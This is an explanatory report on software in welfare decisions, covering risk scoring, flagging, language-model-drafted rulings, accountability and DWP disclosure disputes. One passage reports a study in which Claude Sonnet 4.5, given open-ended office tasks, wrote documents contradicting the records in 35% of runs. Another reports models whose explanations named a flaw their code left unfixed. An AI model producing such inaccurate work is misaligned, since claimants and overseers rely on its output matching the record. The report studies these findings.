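# Algorithmic Decision Systems in Public Benefits, from Risk Scores to Generated Rulings

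## How a benefit decision is made and where software enters it

Algorithmic decision systems in public benefits are computer programs that help welfare agencies decide who receives a benefit, how much, and whether earlier payments were correct. The simplest apply a statute's income limits to the figures on a form. The newest are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and since 2024 some agencies have begun using them to draft rulings. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project on eight European countries, describes both kinds, as well as programs that predict risk. According to the OECD (2025), agencies in its mostly wealthy member countries use artificial intelligence mainly to support clients, automate back-office work and detect fraud.

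A British minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most UK benefits, had deployed 58 "automations" and that these had handled 44.46 million claims. The figures are hard to interpret because "automation" can mean any technology that replaces human work, as the barristers' magazine Counsel points out in reporting them.

### One claim from application to appeal

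The World Bank (2025) divides the delivery of social assistance into four stages: assess, enrol, provide and manage. A finer division shows more clearly where software enters. Ana, an invented claimant, works part-time in a warehouse, lives in a rented flat with two children and has just lost half her shifts. She claims a benefit that depends on income.

The applicant begins with an online form, where she states her earnings, her rent and who lives with her. Software can answer her questions, sort the documents she uploads or fill in the form beforehand. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes prefilled forms in the Dutch child benefit scheme. When parents register a birth, the municipality sends the record to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computers prepare an application that the parents only need to check.

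Next, the agency verifies Ana's statements against payslips, tax data and the population register. A program can report any mismatch, or it can estimate from past cases how likely her claim is to be wrong. The DWP makes such an estimate when someone requests an advance on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, and sends the higher-scoring requests to staff.

Heavy verification drives away people who qualify. In Catalonia, the law requires energy companies to keep supplying poor households that cannot pay, but confirming that a household qualified took five data exchanges, three consent steps and a manual assessment. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* cites an estimate that more than half of eligible households missed out because of complexity and paperwork. A regional consortium has since built a program that gathers the data, checks eligibility and fills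 in the report.

To decide eligibility, a person or a computer must apply the law to the facts. This can be arithmetic, such as checking whether Ana's income falls below a limit, or it can require judgement, such as deciding whether the friend who sleeps at her flat four nights a week counts as a partner. According to Zouridis and colleagues, computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Civil servants made the rest, either because the system had marked a possible fraud risk or because a case had international aspects and the database lacked the facts. The software therefore also determined which families a person would consider.

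Payment also involves decisions. Ana's amount changes whenever her hours do. Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns six or twelve, and parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it, so they have little occasion to dispute it.

Some months later the agency reviews the claim. The DWP calculates a risk score for every recipient of housing benefit and sends local authorities a list of awards to re-examine. Suppose Ana's employer has reported one month's wages twice. Her file now shows income she never had, and the agency concludes that it has paid her too much. It then tries to recover the debt. A program may calculate the sum, issue the letters, deduct instalments from later payments and rank debts by the chance of collecting them. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines already uses data analysis to identify the debts it is more likely to collect.

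Ana can appeal. Usually an official first reconsiders the decision, and then an independent tribunal hears the case. In US unemployment insurance, the first hearing takes place inside the agency, before an official called a referee. An appeal may be the first time anyone reads the whole file. Language models that draft rulings are also used at this stage. Over the life of one claim, software may score it, flag a mismatch, assist the caseworker (the official who handles the claim) or produce the decision.

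### Errors and who pays for them

An overpayment is money paid beyond what the law allows. It may come from a lie, a claimant's honest mistake or the agency's own mistake, and only the lie is fraud. The government bears the loss unless the agency recovers the money from the claimant, who has often already spent it on rent. Ana's case is worse because her overpayment exists only in the records, so recovery would take money she was legally entitled to.

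An underpaid claimant loses the difference for as long as the error lasts. Wrongful denial means refusing or stopping a benefit for someone who is entitled to it. The claimant loses the whole sum, and landlords and relatives often bear part of the loss. A false accusation of fraud can bring penalties or prosecution on top of the lost income, and it also takes up the agency's investigators' time.

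Agencies can find wrong payments more easily than wrong refusals, because every payment leaves a record that auditors can sample. If a claimant doesn't challenge a wrong refusal, the closed file looks the same as one for a correct refusal. A household that gives up halfway through the form may leave no record at all. An agency that counts only the overpayments it prevents will therefore miss much of the harm caused by wrong refusals and abandoned applications.

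Errors also spread from one agency to another. In the Netherlands, another body uses the child benefit decision when it decides on a means-tested supplement, and the income that the tax office establishes goes into a national database that other agencies rely on. Zouridis and colleagues found that these agencies expected citizens to notice wrong data, although the procedure for changing it did not always work well. Some systems could not delete a decision that the agency had withdrawn, so staff could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

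### Coded rules, trained models and language models

Writers often use "AI" for programs that have little in common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 highly cited papers and found that 31% opened with one kind of system and then studied another, while 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Its typology has five classes, but knowing three technologies is enough to follow most benefit cases.

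*Coded rules* are eligibility law written as fixed program instructions. A programmer turns "a household qualifies if its income is below the limit" into a comparison between two numbers. The program does not learn from data, and the same facts always give the same result, so an expert can in principle trace a wrong answer to a line of code or a wrong input. But in the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, decades of additions had left decision rules that even the IT experts could not isolate. Even a rule that is easy to read can discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment and so denies them to women who have taken maternity leave.

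To build a *model trained on past cases*, the agency assembles old claims, each with its details (age of the claim, type of housing, earlier changes of address) and a label recording whether investigators found it wrong. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weight on each detail until the model's output matches the labels as closely as possible. The finished model returns a number for each new claim. People chose the examples, the details and the label, but nobody wrote the rule that produces the number. Such a model reproduces past practice, including its faults. If investigators mostly checked one group, the examples of fraud will mostly come from that group. Experts can inspect the weights of a simple model, but they have to test a more complicated one by checking what it returns for different claims.

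A *language model* is also a trained model, but it is trained on an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. Staff give it written instructions and documents, and it generates an answer piece by piece, so the same model can summarise a file, suggest a question or draft a refusal without new training. An outside company has usually built it, so the agency controls neither the training data nor the design. When someone asks the model for its reasons, it generates them the same way it generates any other text. They may be fluent and still not reflect what produced the outcome, which is a serious problem in benefits law because claimants need true reasons to appeal.

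### False positives, base rates and thresholds

Four terms help describe how well a tool picks out claims for checking. A *false positive* is a correct claim that the tool marks as wrong or fraudulent. The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are wrong or fraudulent, whether or not the tool marks them. *Precision* is the share of marked claims that are wrong or fraudulent. The *threshold* is the score above which the agency acts.

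People set the threshold for flagging a claim. A lower threshold flags more incorrect claims but also more correct ones. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually incorrect, depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the tool. When few claims are incorrect, even a good tool can flag more correct claims than incorrect ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in that situation, because a tool that flagged nothing would be right about nearly every claim. The harm from a false positive depends on what the agency does next. A caseworker may briefly review the file and close it, or the agency may stop the person's payments.

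### Accountability and error-checking

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in 2007 that "accountability" had come to mean almost anything good about government. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable.

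In Ana's case the actor is the agency, and the forum might be a tribunal, an audit office, an ombudsman or a parliament. Ana is a weak forum because she can ask why she owes money but cannot cancel the debt. Her right of appeal matters because it brings the agency before a body that can cancel it. Consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot enforce their findings and depend on parliament to press the minister. Publishing the program's source code would not be enough for accountability on Bovens's definition, because transparency alone does not oblige anyone to answer to a particular questioner.

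It can be difficult to identify who is responsible for a decision, because a policy officer may have interpreted the statute, a contractor programmed it, an employer supplied the wrong wages and a caseworker approved the letter. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. Courts often avoid it by treating the organisation as a single actor, so they don't have to divide blame among its staff.

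Error-checking is a separate activity that covers any procedure for finding wrong decisions, whether or not anyone has to answer for them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes two such procedures for agencies that use AI: comparing the evidence cited in an explanation with the record, and monitoring how often officials reject the system's recommendations, since an official who never rejects one is probably not reviewing anything. An agency could do both diligently and still answer to no one. Conversely, a tribunal may hold the agency fully to account for Ana's debt while the same payroll fault remains undiscovered in thousands of other files.

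### From the counter to the design office

Before computers, worries about accountability centred on the officials who met claimants. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that these "street-level bureaucrats" make policy as well as carry it out, because rules never settle every case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced how computers changed officials' discretion, or power to choose, and distinguished three forms of organisation.

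| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Room for choice in carrying out the law | Ample | Little | None |

Their main example is Dutch student grants. Officials once knew their applicants personally and judged need as they saw fit. They gave women less because they reasoned that women could sew their own clothes, and one department head decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the step before it, so computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed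 decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided; a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. A decade later students had begun to enter the data themselves.

Discretion in this process moved to the people who defined vague terms, chose the data and linked one agency's system to another's. Their choices had legal weight. For example, the designers of the student finance system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court rejected. Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in consistency, but also a new kind of arbitrariness in which circumstances the designers left out have no effect on the decision. They proposed that parliament examine how agencies turn law into code, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens raise circumstances the program cannot handle.

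A footnote in Bovens and Zouridis's article cites research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that most errors occurred where an expert system only partly supported officials, because the officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis suggested that the screen-level office might therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. Their suggestion bears on the modern promise to keep a human in charge.

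The account is based on two Dutch agencies, and its authors wrote that it applies to large offices that process routine cases. In a later update, Zouridis and colleagues report a study by Jorna and Wagenaar that complicates it. Front-line staff in the study kept their discretion after computerisation, but managers could not see this because they saw only the system's reports. Zouridis and colleagues also add data analysts to the people with discretion, and say that they have not addressed artificial intelligence.

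Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers suited law with an if/then structure, and were much less suited to law that asks an official to weigh interests. Language models have removed that limit. An agency can instruct a model to decide whether a worker had "good cause" to leave a job, and it will return an answer with reasons, even though no designer has settled what the phrase means. Discretion is again exercised case by case, but by the model instead of an official. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023) compares AI systems in administration to street-level bureaucrats, and warns that they often behave like indifferent ones. Old benefit offices had both lenient and strict officials, but an agency that runs a single model may be equally lenient or strict with everybody.

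In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested how language models behave with this kind of latitude. They placed ten models that could open and write files in four simulated public-service offices, none of which handled benefits. Under open-ended instructions, the models opened the office's records in 96.9% of runs but produced any work in only 18.7%. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but opened the records in only half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to look at the files and see what needed doing, worked on a pending matter in 87% of its runs, far more than the others, and in 35% wrote a document that contradicted the records. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the difficulty for oversight does not depend on them. A citizen can work out how the program will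 treat her if it publishes a decision tree, as Bovens and Zouridis recommended, but not if it publishes only the instruction "see what needs doing."

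## What separates scoring, flagging, assisting and deciding

Coded rules, trained models and language models can each do several jobs in a benefits office. A coded rule can mark a mismatch between two records or refuse a claim outright, and a language model can summarise a file or draft the refusal. Four questions help to establish what a program does to a claimant, whatever technology is behind it:

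- What does the program produce?
- What changes for the claimant at once?
- Who acts next?
- What happens if nobody acts?

*Scoring* produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. A score alone does no harm to Ana, the invented claimant who lost half her shifts. If staff never use it to choose claims for checking, her payments continue.

*Flagging* produces an alert about a specific mismatch or possible error in one claimant's case. The alert stays open until a caseworker looks into it.

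*Assisting* means giving information, a summary or a suggestion to a caseworker who already has the file and will decide the case. If the caseworker does nothing, the applicant gets no decision.

*Deciding* produces a grant, refusal, suspension or debt that takes effect without a person considering the case. Ana's money or legal position changes immediately, and it is up to her to challenge the decision. If she doesn't notice or understand it, it remains in effect.

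| Function | Output | Immediate change for the claimant | Who acts next | If nobody acts | Question for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A number | None | Staff who choose claims to check | Payments continue | Who sets the threshold, and whose claims do staff check most? |
| Flagging | An alert on one case | None | A caseworker, who looks into it | The alert stays open and payments continue | How reliable are the records, and how soon does someone look? |
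| Assisting | Information, a summary or a suggestion | None | The caseworker, who decides | The claim stays undecided | Does the caseworker still form a judgement? |
| Generated ruling | A complete decision with reasons, unsigned | None until an official signs | The official who signs | The agency issues no ruling | Did the official decide the case or only approve the text? |
| Deciding | A grant, refusal, suspension or debt | Money or legal position changes | The claimant, who must appeal | The decision stands | What law authorises it, and who can quickly reverse it? |

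The question about inaction matters in practice because benefit offices have backlogs. The entries for scores and flags apply to claims that the agency is already paying. But if Ana's claim is new, she gets nothing until the agency approves it, so an alert that waits three weeks for a caseworker can cost her three weeks' income.

Generated rulings, such as the appeal decisions that a language model drafts for Nevada's unemployment agency, fall between assisting and deciding. A draft has no more effect than a summary until an official signs it, but it has the content of a decision. With a summary, the caseworker still has to decide whether the friend who sleeps at Ana's flat counts as a partner, whereas a draft ruling already contains an answer and a paragraph justifying it.

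Systems that draft rulings are hard to classify as assisting or deciding because their function depends on what the official does before signing, which may leave little trace. A referee who considers the evidence and agrees with the draft issues the same document as one who signs without opening the file. Written reasons used to be some evidence that an official had thought about the case, since somebody had to compose them. A signed draft doesn't provide that evidence, so the agency has to look elsewhere, for instance in logs of which documents the official opened and what the official changed.

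### One model connected in four ways

Suppose a trained model processes Ana's file, including the month's wages her employer reported twice, and gives it a score of 82 out of 100. A higher score means a claim is more likely to be wrong. The agency can use this score in several ways.

The agency can use the points to sort a queue, so that staff review Ana's claim this month instead of next year. It can raise an alert on every claim above 80 points, and a caseworker then sees the alert, calls the employer and finds the duplicate. It can suggest an outcome, so that the caseworker opens the file to find "suspend" already selected and a letter ready to send. Or it can connect the model to the payment system and stop payments automatically at 80 points. Ana may then not find out until she cannot pay her rent.

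The model is identical in each office, with the same training data, the same weights and the same 82 points. An accuracy test would give the same result in each, but the model's mistakes would have different consequences. Suppose 1,000 claims score above 80 points and 300 of them are wrong, a precision of 30%. An agency that only uses the scores to sort its queue carries out 700 unnecessary reviews, while an agency that stops payments leaves 700 households without money they are entitled to. Where the software suggests an outcome, the number of wrongly suspended households depends on how often caseworkers accept wrong suggestions.

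Whether a system scores, flags, assists or decides therefore depends on what the agency connects the model's output to, not on the model itself. An agency can turn a score into a decision by changing one setting, without retraining the model, and a public register that lists only models may not show the change. The model's quality still matters, but nobody can judge whether it is good enough without knowing how the agency uses its output. A level of precision that is tolerable for sorting cases may be indefensible for stopping payments.

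Sorting can also work in the claimant's favour. The DWP runs a model on the messages that Universal Credit claimants send to their case managers. The model uses the wording to predict which messages may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer the urgent ones sooner. A false positive takes a few minutes of a caseworker's time, but the tool would be very different if the same prediction triggered a visit from social services.

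### Cut-offs, suspensions, signatures and poverty scores

A score with a fixed cut-off can be a flag or a decision, depending on what happens to cases above and below it. One example is the DWP's model for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people still waiting for their first payment. According to the DWP's December 2025 transparency record, the employee who approves or declines a high-risk request sees no risk rating and does not know that the model produced the referral, and the department mixes in a control group of other requests. These are real precautions against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

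When the model flags a request as high risk, the claimant gets no advance until an employee approves it. For requests that staff approve, the median delay is one day. The record also mentions low-risk requests "that are approved automatically", although it states, "There is no automated decision making." The department may mean that the model never approves or refuses anything and that other software issues the approval. Even so, money goes out without a person considering the case, which is an automated decision as defined here. People rarely object to a quick approval, and officials may have come to use "decision" mainly for refusals. But an approval can also be wrong, and a wrong one leaves the claimant with a debt because the advance must be repaid.

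A flag that suspends payment until someone clears it is easier to classify. It is an automated decision with a review afterwards, because the claimant's money stops immediately and stays stopped if nobody acts. The DWP once worked roughly this way. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* quotes Neil Couling, a senior official, telling MPs: "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend." The department now puts a claim on hold only if the claimant fails to respond to investigators. Even if staff imposed the earlier suspensions by hand, they had nothing to consider, because the policy was to suspend every case. Couling attributed the change to feedback from claimants and their representatives, and added that officials had cleared pandemic backlogs and could investigate faster. He did not attribute it to a better model. The department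 changed what a flag does to a payment, much as in the thought experiment, and this removed a serious harm. It had never disclosed how many claims it suspended, so outsiders cannot tell how large the harm was.

If an official would have signed a draft refusal as readily as a draft grant, the model that wrote the draft decided the case. Signing within minutes doesn't by itself show this, because a referee can properly check a missed deadline in two minutes but may need a day for a disputed dismissal. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026), of the International Labour Office, lists what a caseworker needs to challenge a recommendation: authority, time, information and institutional incentives. An official with a target of forty rulings a day may have the legal power to reject a draft but no practical opportunity to do so.

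Poverty scores raise a different difficulty. In countries where many people work informally, agencies often have no reliable record of income. They use a *proxy means test*, which estimates a household's resources from things that officials can observe, such as the building materials of the house, the number of children and the appliances. A survey supplies the weights. In simplified form,

estimated resources = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

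where each *x* is an observed feature, each *b* is its weight and *a* is a constant. If a programme's rules admit households whose estimate falls below a cut-off *c*, the score sets eligibility. No caseworker needs to weigh it, and a household on the wrong side of *c* gets nothing unless it succeeds in challenging the result. By the four tests this is a decision, even though its output is a number.

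It also changes what a claimant can dispute. Under an ordinary means test, Ana's eligibility depends by law on her earnings, and she can prove the agency wrong with payslips. Under a proxy means test, eligibility depends on the formula's result, so a household can be destitute and still have a "correct" score above the cut-off. It can show that officials miscounted its rooms, but evidence of its poverty may be legally irrelevant.

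Secrecy added to this problem in Colombia's Sisbén, a national system that classifies households by living conditions so that social programmes can select recipients. Frota reports that the parameters it used to estimate income capacity were confidential, so households could not check the calculation. Jordan's Takaful cash-transfer programme ranks households by estimated need. Where an agency pays households in rank order until the budget runs out, a household's result also depends on other households' data. It can lose its place even if its own circumstances haven't changed, and it might need to see other households' files to show that the ranking was wrong.

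Frota cites research by Kidd and Athias finding that proxy means tests may exclude more than 70% of the people they are meant to reach. Studies in Togo and Indonesia found that machine learning improves accuracy, but households still move in and out of poverty after the survey, and many are close to the line. Frota concludes that a prediction may inform a decision about entitlement but must not be the decision. Defenders of these tests can answer that the realistic alternative is often to let a village official decide, and officials have favourites. That is a reasonable argument for using an estimate, but it doesn't justify keeping the formula secret or refusing to hear a household that can prove its poverty in another way.

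### When producing a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar question about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it gave her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy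 law.

The court's argument runs as follows.

1. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when that decision is based solely on automated processing, and when it has legal effects on a person or affects them "similarly significantly".
2. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble includes "a measure" that affects someone in these ways, so the word is broad enough to cover the result of calculating a probability about a person.
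3. SCHUFA's calculation is automated. It is "profiling", which the GDPR defines as using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
4. The bank draws strongly on the result. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself affects the applicant significantly.
5. Therefore, where the score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

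The court supported this conclusion by considering what would happen if the score were treated as merely preparatory. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain it to OQ, but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to get round the law.

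The ruling did not ban credit scores, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a national law with suitable safeguards. The court also left OQ's dispute to the national court. As the CJEU explains in its press release, it interprets EU law and the national court then decides the case.

Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) raises the most practical objection. One bank may refuse everyone below a certain score, while another treats the score as one factor among ten. On the court's reasoning, the score is a decision in the first case but may not be in the second. Yet SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know who will use the score or how. Genicot generally welcomes the judgment but suggests treating every credit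 score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of later use.

"Strongly" is also vague. Refusal in almost all cases clearly qualifies, but the court did not say whether refusal in 60% of cases would. A low score may be close to decisive even if a high one does not guarantee approval, so the same scoring system could count as making decisions about people with low scores but only as providing information about everyone else.

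The reasoning fits some benefit systems better than others. The DWP's housing benefit reviews have SCHUFA's three-sided structure, since the department produces the scores, local authorities act on them and the claimant may find that neither can fully explain. With Universal Credit advances, one department does both, so the argument from the gap falls away and only the argument from strong reliance remains. (The judgment does not bind British courts, because the UK has left the EU, but its reasoning can still serve as a test.)

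Applying the reliance test to advances requires knowing how often a high-risk result leads to refusal. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior civil servant (Schofield, 2025), reports that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk. The letter does not give the total number identified as high risk, and the transparency record withholds the scale of use. SCHUFA's logic would clearly apply if staff rejected nine in ten of these high-risk requests. If they rejected one in ten, the model would not determine refusals, although it would still determine who has to wait. The judges did not have to decide whether a day's wait is a "similarly significant" effect for someone with no money for food.

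### The dispute over "directly"

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by characteristics protected under UK equality law, such as age, race and disability. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", then described savings targets, extra staff and new legal powers.

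Spencer's question did not contain the word "directly". The DWP's own documents repeatedly use "refer" to describe what happens to advances. The transparency record states that the model "sends referrals in real time to a human decision maker". The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), discusses requests "referred by the model" and compares referral rates between age groups, which is part of what Spencer wanted to know.

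The answer may still be literally true. "Fraud investigation" could mean a formal inquiry by specialist investigators rather than an employee's check before payment. A request for an advance is not strictly a claim, and the DWP treats entitlement to Universal Credit separately. "Directly" could exclude any case that a person handles between the model and the investigators. On any of these readings the count could be zero, even though the model has marked at least the 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The distinction matters somewhat, because a check by someone who cannot see the risk rating is much milder than a criminal inquiry. But the minister could have explained it in a sentence and then given the numbers.

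The number of people affected is also much larger than the number refused. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the advances model profiled around one million people in a year. Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) uses Schofield's figures to estimate about 2,300 rejections a year, less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. An MP who asks about fraud investigations will miss almost everyone the model profiled.

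The department's descriptions of its automation have varied before. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform organisation JUSTICE, recorded that the DWP denied making automated decisions. The DWP said that it automated only "rules-based processing steps", because the law requires the Secretary of State to make social security decisions. JUSTICE nevertheless found that automation was causing significant errors in decisions. In a January 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a minister acknowledged automated decision-making "in some areas" but denied that the department used AI to automate decisions about access to services. The department may have changed its practice between 2021 and 2026, or only how it describes that practice.

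It also matters for new tools. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the DWP is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. The DWP says staff will make all decisions. A review is not necessarily a fraud investigation, so the October wording could remain true no matter how many claims the model selected.

The four questions avoid much of this. For a high-risk advance request, the software produces a probability, the claimant waits, an employee acts next, and if the employee does nothing, the claimant gets no advance. An MP could ask how many requests waited for an employee because of a model's output, and how many of those the department later paid. The department would find it hard to answer "none" by redefining "investigation".

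### Governing by function or by effect

Supporters of governing by function argue that checks should be placed where mistakes can happen. A ranking needs tests of who ranks highest, a flag needs accurate records and a time limit, a suggestion needs a caseworker able to reject it, and an automated decision needs legal authority and a fast way to reverse it. An agency also knows the function before launch, because its own engineers connect the score to its use. This partly answers Genicot's objection, at least where the agency that produces the score also controls its use.

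Frota instead sorts systems by technique: fixed legal rules, statistical formulas that a person can inspect, and machine learning. This helps someone preparing a challenge, who might need the wording of a rule in one case and an audit of training data in another. It is little help in judging urgency. A fixed rule that stops Ana's rent money is more urgent than a sophisticated model that sorts her messages, and Frota agrees that the policy behind a system matters more than the technology.

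The rival approach is to regulate systems by their effect on the claimant, so that serious consequences bring strong duties whatever the agency calls the system. The argument for it is that functional categories let agencies choose the one with the lightest duties, which they have an incentive to do. An official can add a signature and call a decision a recommendation, or add an intermediate step and call a referral indirect. Ana goes without money for a week either way. The judges in SCHUFA leaned towards this approach, since they relied on what usually happened to the applicant rather than on the company's account of its role.

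But effects are harder to know in advance. A one-day delay that is trivial for a claimant with savings is serious for one without. Small effects on a million people can also go unnoticed because no one suffers enough to complain. And an agency can't tell from the effect alone what to repair.

Agencies would do better to use a system's effect to decide how much protection a claimant gets, and its function to decide where to put that protection. If Ana's money stops, she needs a quick remedy whatever the cause. If it stopped because an alert on her new application sat unread, the agency needs more caseworkers or a deadline after which it pays her anyway. If a score stopped it automatically, the agency should disconnect the model from the payment system.

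## Risk scores that choose whom to check

Agencies can check only some of their claims, and a risk score is one way to choose which. Even if the score stops no payments, it determines whose file an official opens. Before a caseworker reads Ana's file, other people have made decisions the caseworker can't see, including what counts as a wrong claim, which old cases the model learned from, and how many claimants to check.

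### From old cases to a referral

The agency first needs a *target*, which is what the score is supposed to predict. "Wrong claims" is too vague, because claims go wrong in several ways. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending for Parliament, separates them. In 2025–26 the DWP overpaid an estimated £6.8 billion through fraud, £2.0 billion through claimants' mistakes and £1.1 billion through officials' mistakes. Claimants also missed out on £1.2 billion through officials' mistakes and £3.7 billion through their own. A model that predicts overpayment is not designed to find claimants who received too little. The auditor also disputes how some errors are classified. When someone misreports income from another benefit, the DWP sometimes records a claimant error even though it has the correct figure in its own records, and the auditor thinks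 this should count as an official error.

The labels on past claims record officials' conclusions, which may be wrong. For the advances model, the DWP takes its labels from the outcomes of past advances. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the training material as historical claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral is only a suspicion, so a model that used referrals as labels would be trained to predict whom staff would suspect.

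The agency then picks the *features*, the details that the model may use. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the British privacy group Big Brother Watch, lists some from a commercial model that councils have used for housing benefit: age, gender, number of children, council tax band, earlier claims and a profile of the postcode. One of the postcode profiles is called "Ethnicity Central", so leaving ethnicity off the list doesn't keep it out of the score.

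The fitting procedure then sets a weight for each feature. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the score is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

where each *x* is a feature, each *b* is its weight and *a* is a constant. Other models replace the sum with hundreds of small decision trees, which can pick up combinations of features.

An agency's budget often determines the threshold. The DWP scores more than two million housing benefit recipients and refers the 400,000 with the highest scores to their councils. If the government paid for only 200,000 reviews, half of those 400,000 people would no longer count as high risk, although nothing about them would have changed.

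Finally, the agency refers Ana's case for a check. She gets a letter asking for payslips, an official looks at them, and the result goes into the records the agency will use to train its next model.

### What past investigations leave out

Investigators rarely choose cases at random, and this distorts the labels. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. In Northgate, investigators checked 1,000 claims at random and found 20 wrong ones. In Southgate, they checked only 100, all after tip-offs, and also found 20. The labelled cases show an error rate of 2% in Northgate and 20% in Southgate. If the data don't record the tip-offs, the model will give Southgate claims higher risk scores because of their address.

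Suppose the agency can make 1,000 checks a year and now sends them all to Southgate. Without tip-offs to guide them, staff find about 20 wrong claims. Southgate's record is now 40 out of 1,100, or 3.6%, which is still higher than Northgate's 2%, so the retrained model sends the next 1,000 checks there too. After ten rounds the figure has fallen to 2.2%, so the distortion is smaller but hasn't disappeared. Northgate has had none of those 10,000 checks, so the agency would not notice if errors there doubled.

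The loop is worse if the agency treats every unchecked claim as correct. Then a district with ten times as many checks appears to have about ten times as many wrong claims, which seems to justify checking it even more.

Officials can also change the outcome that the model learns from. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this decision dependency. Suppose staff phone claimants whose wages look odd, the claimants correct the figure, and no overpayment follows. A model trained on the final records will learn that odd wages carry little risk of overpayment. In child welfare, models with this fault rated children as low risk because earlier help had worked.

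In Zhang and Coston's notation, *Y* is the recorded outcome, *X* the features and *Y*(0) the outcome if nobody had intervened. The agency wants to estimate E[*Y*(0) | *X*], but ordinary training estimates E[*Y* | *X*]. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened. Another is to weight those cases by one divided by their chance of no intervention. The same weighting can help with selective checking, so a checked claim that had a one in ten chance of being checked counts ten times. But the weighting fails if some kinds of claim had no chance of being checked, or if investigators acted on a tip-off missing from the data. Random checks avoid both problems because everyone has a known chance of selection.

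Agencies that ask a language model to build their score need to state this explicitly in the prompt. Zhang and Coston had 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the prompt gave no hint about decision dependency, the newest five models, tested after September 2026 releases, dealt with it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the code was right at least 99% of the time.

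### One hundred thousand claims

To see the effect of a low base rate, suppose an agency scores 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. The model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

- There are 2,000 wrong claims, and the model marks 1,600 of them.
- There are 98,000 correct claims, and the model marks 9,800 of them.
- Staff receive 11,400 referrals, so precision is 1,600 / 11,400, or 14%.

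About six in seven of the people referred have done nothing wrong, and the score misses 400 wrong claims. It is still far better than chance, since 11,400 claims picked at random would include only 228 wrong ones. The agency could truthfully advertise the tool as seven times better than random selection.

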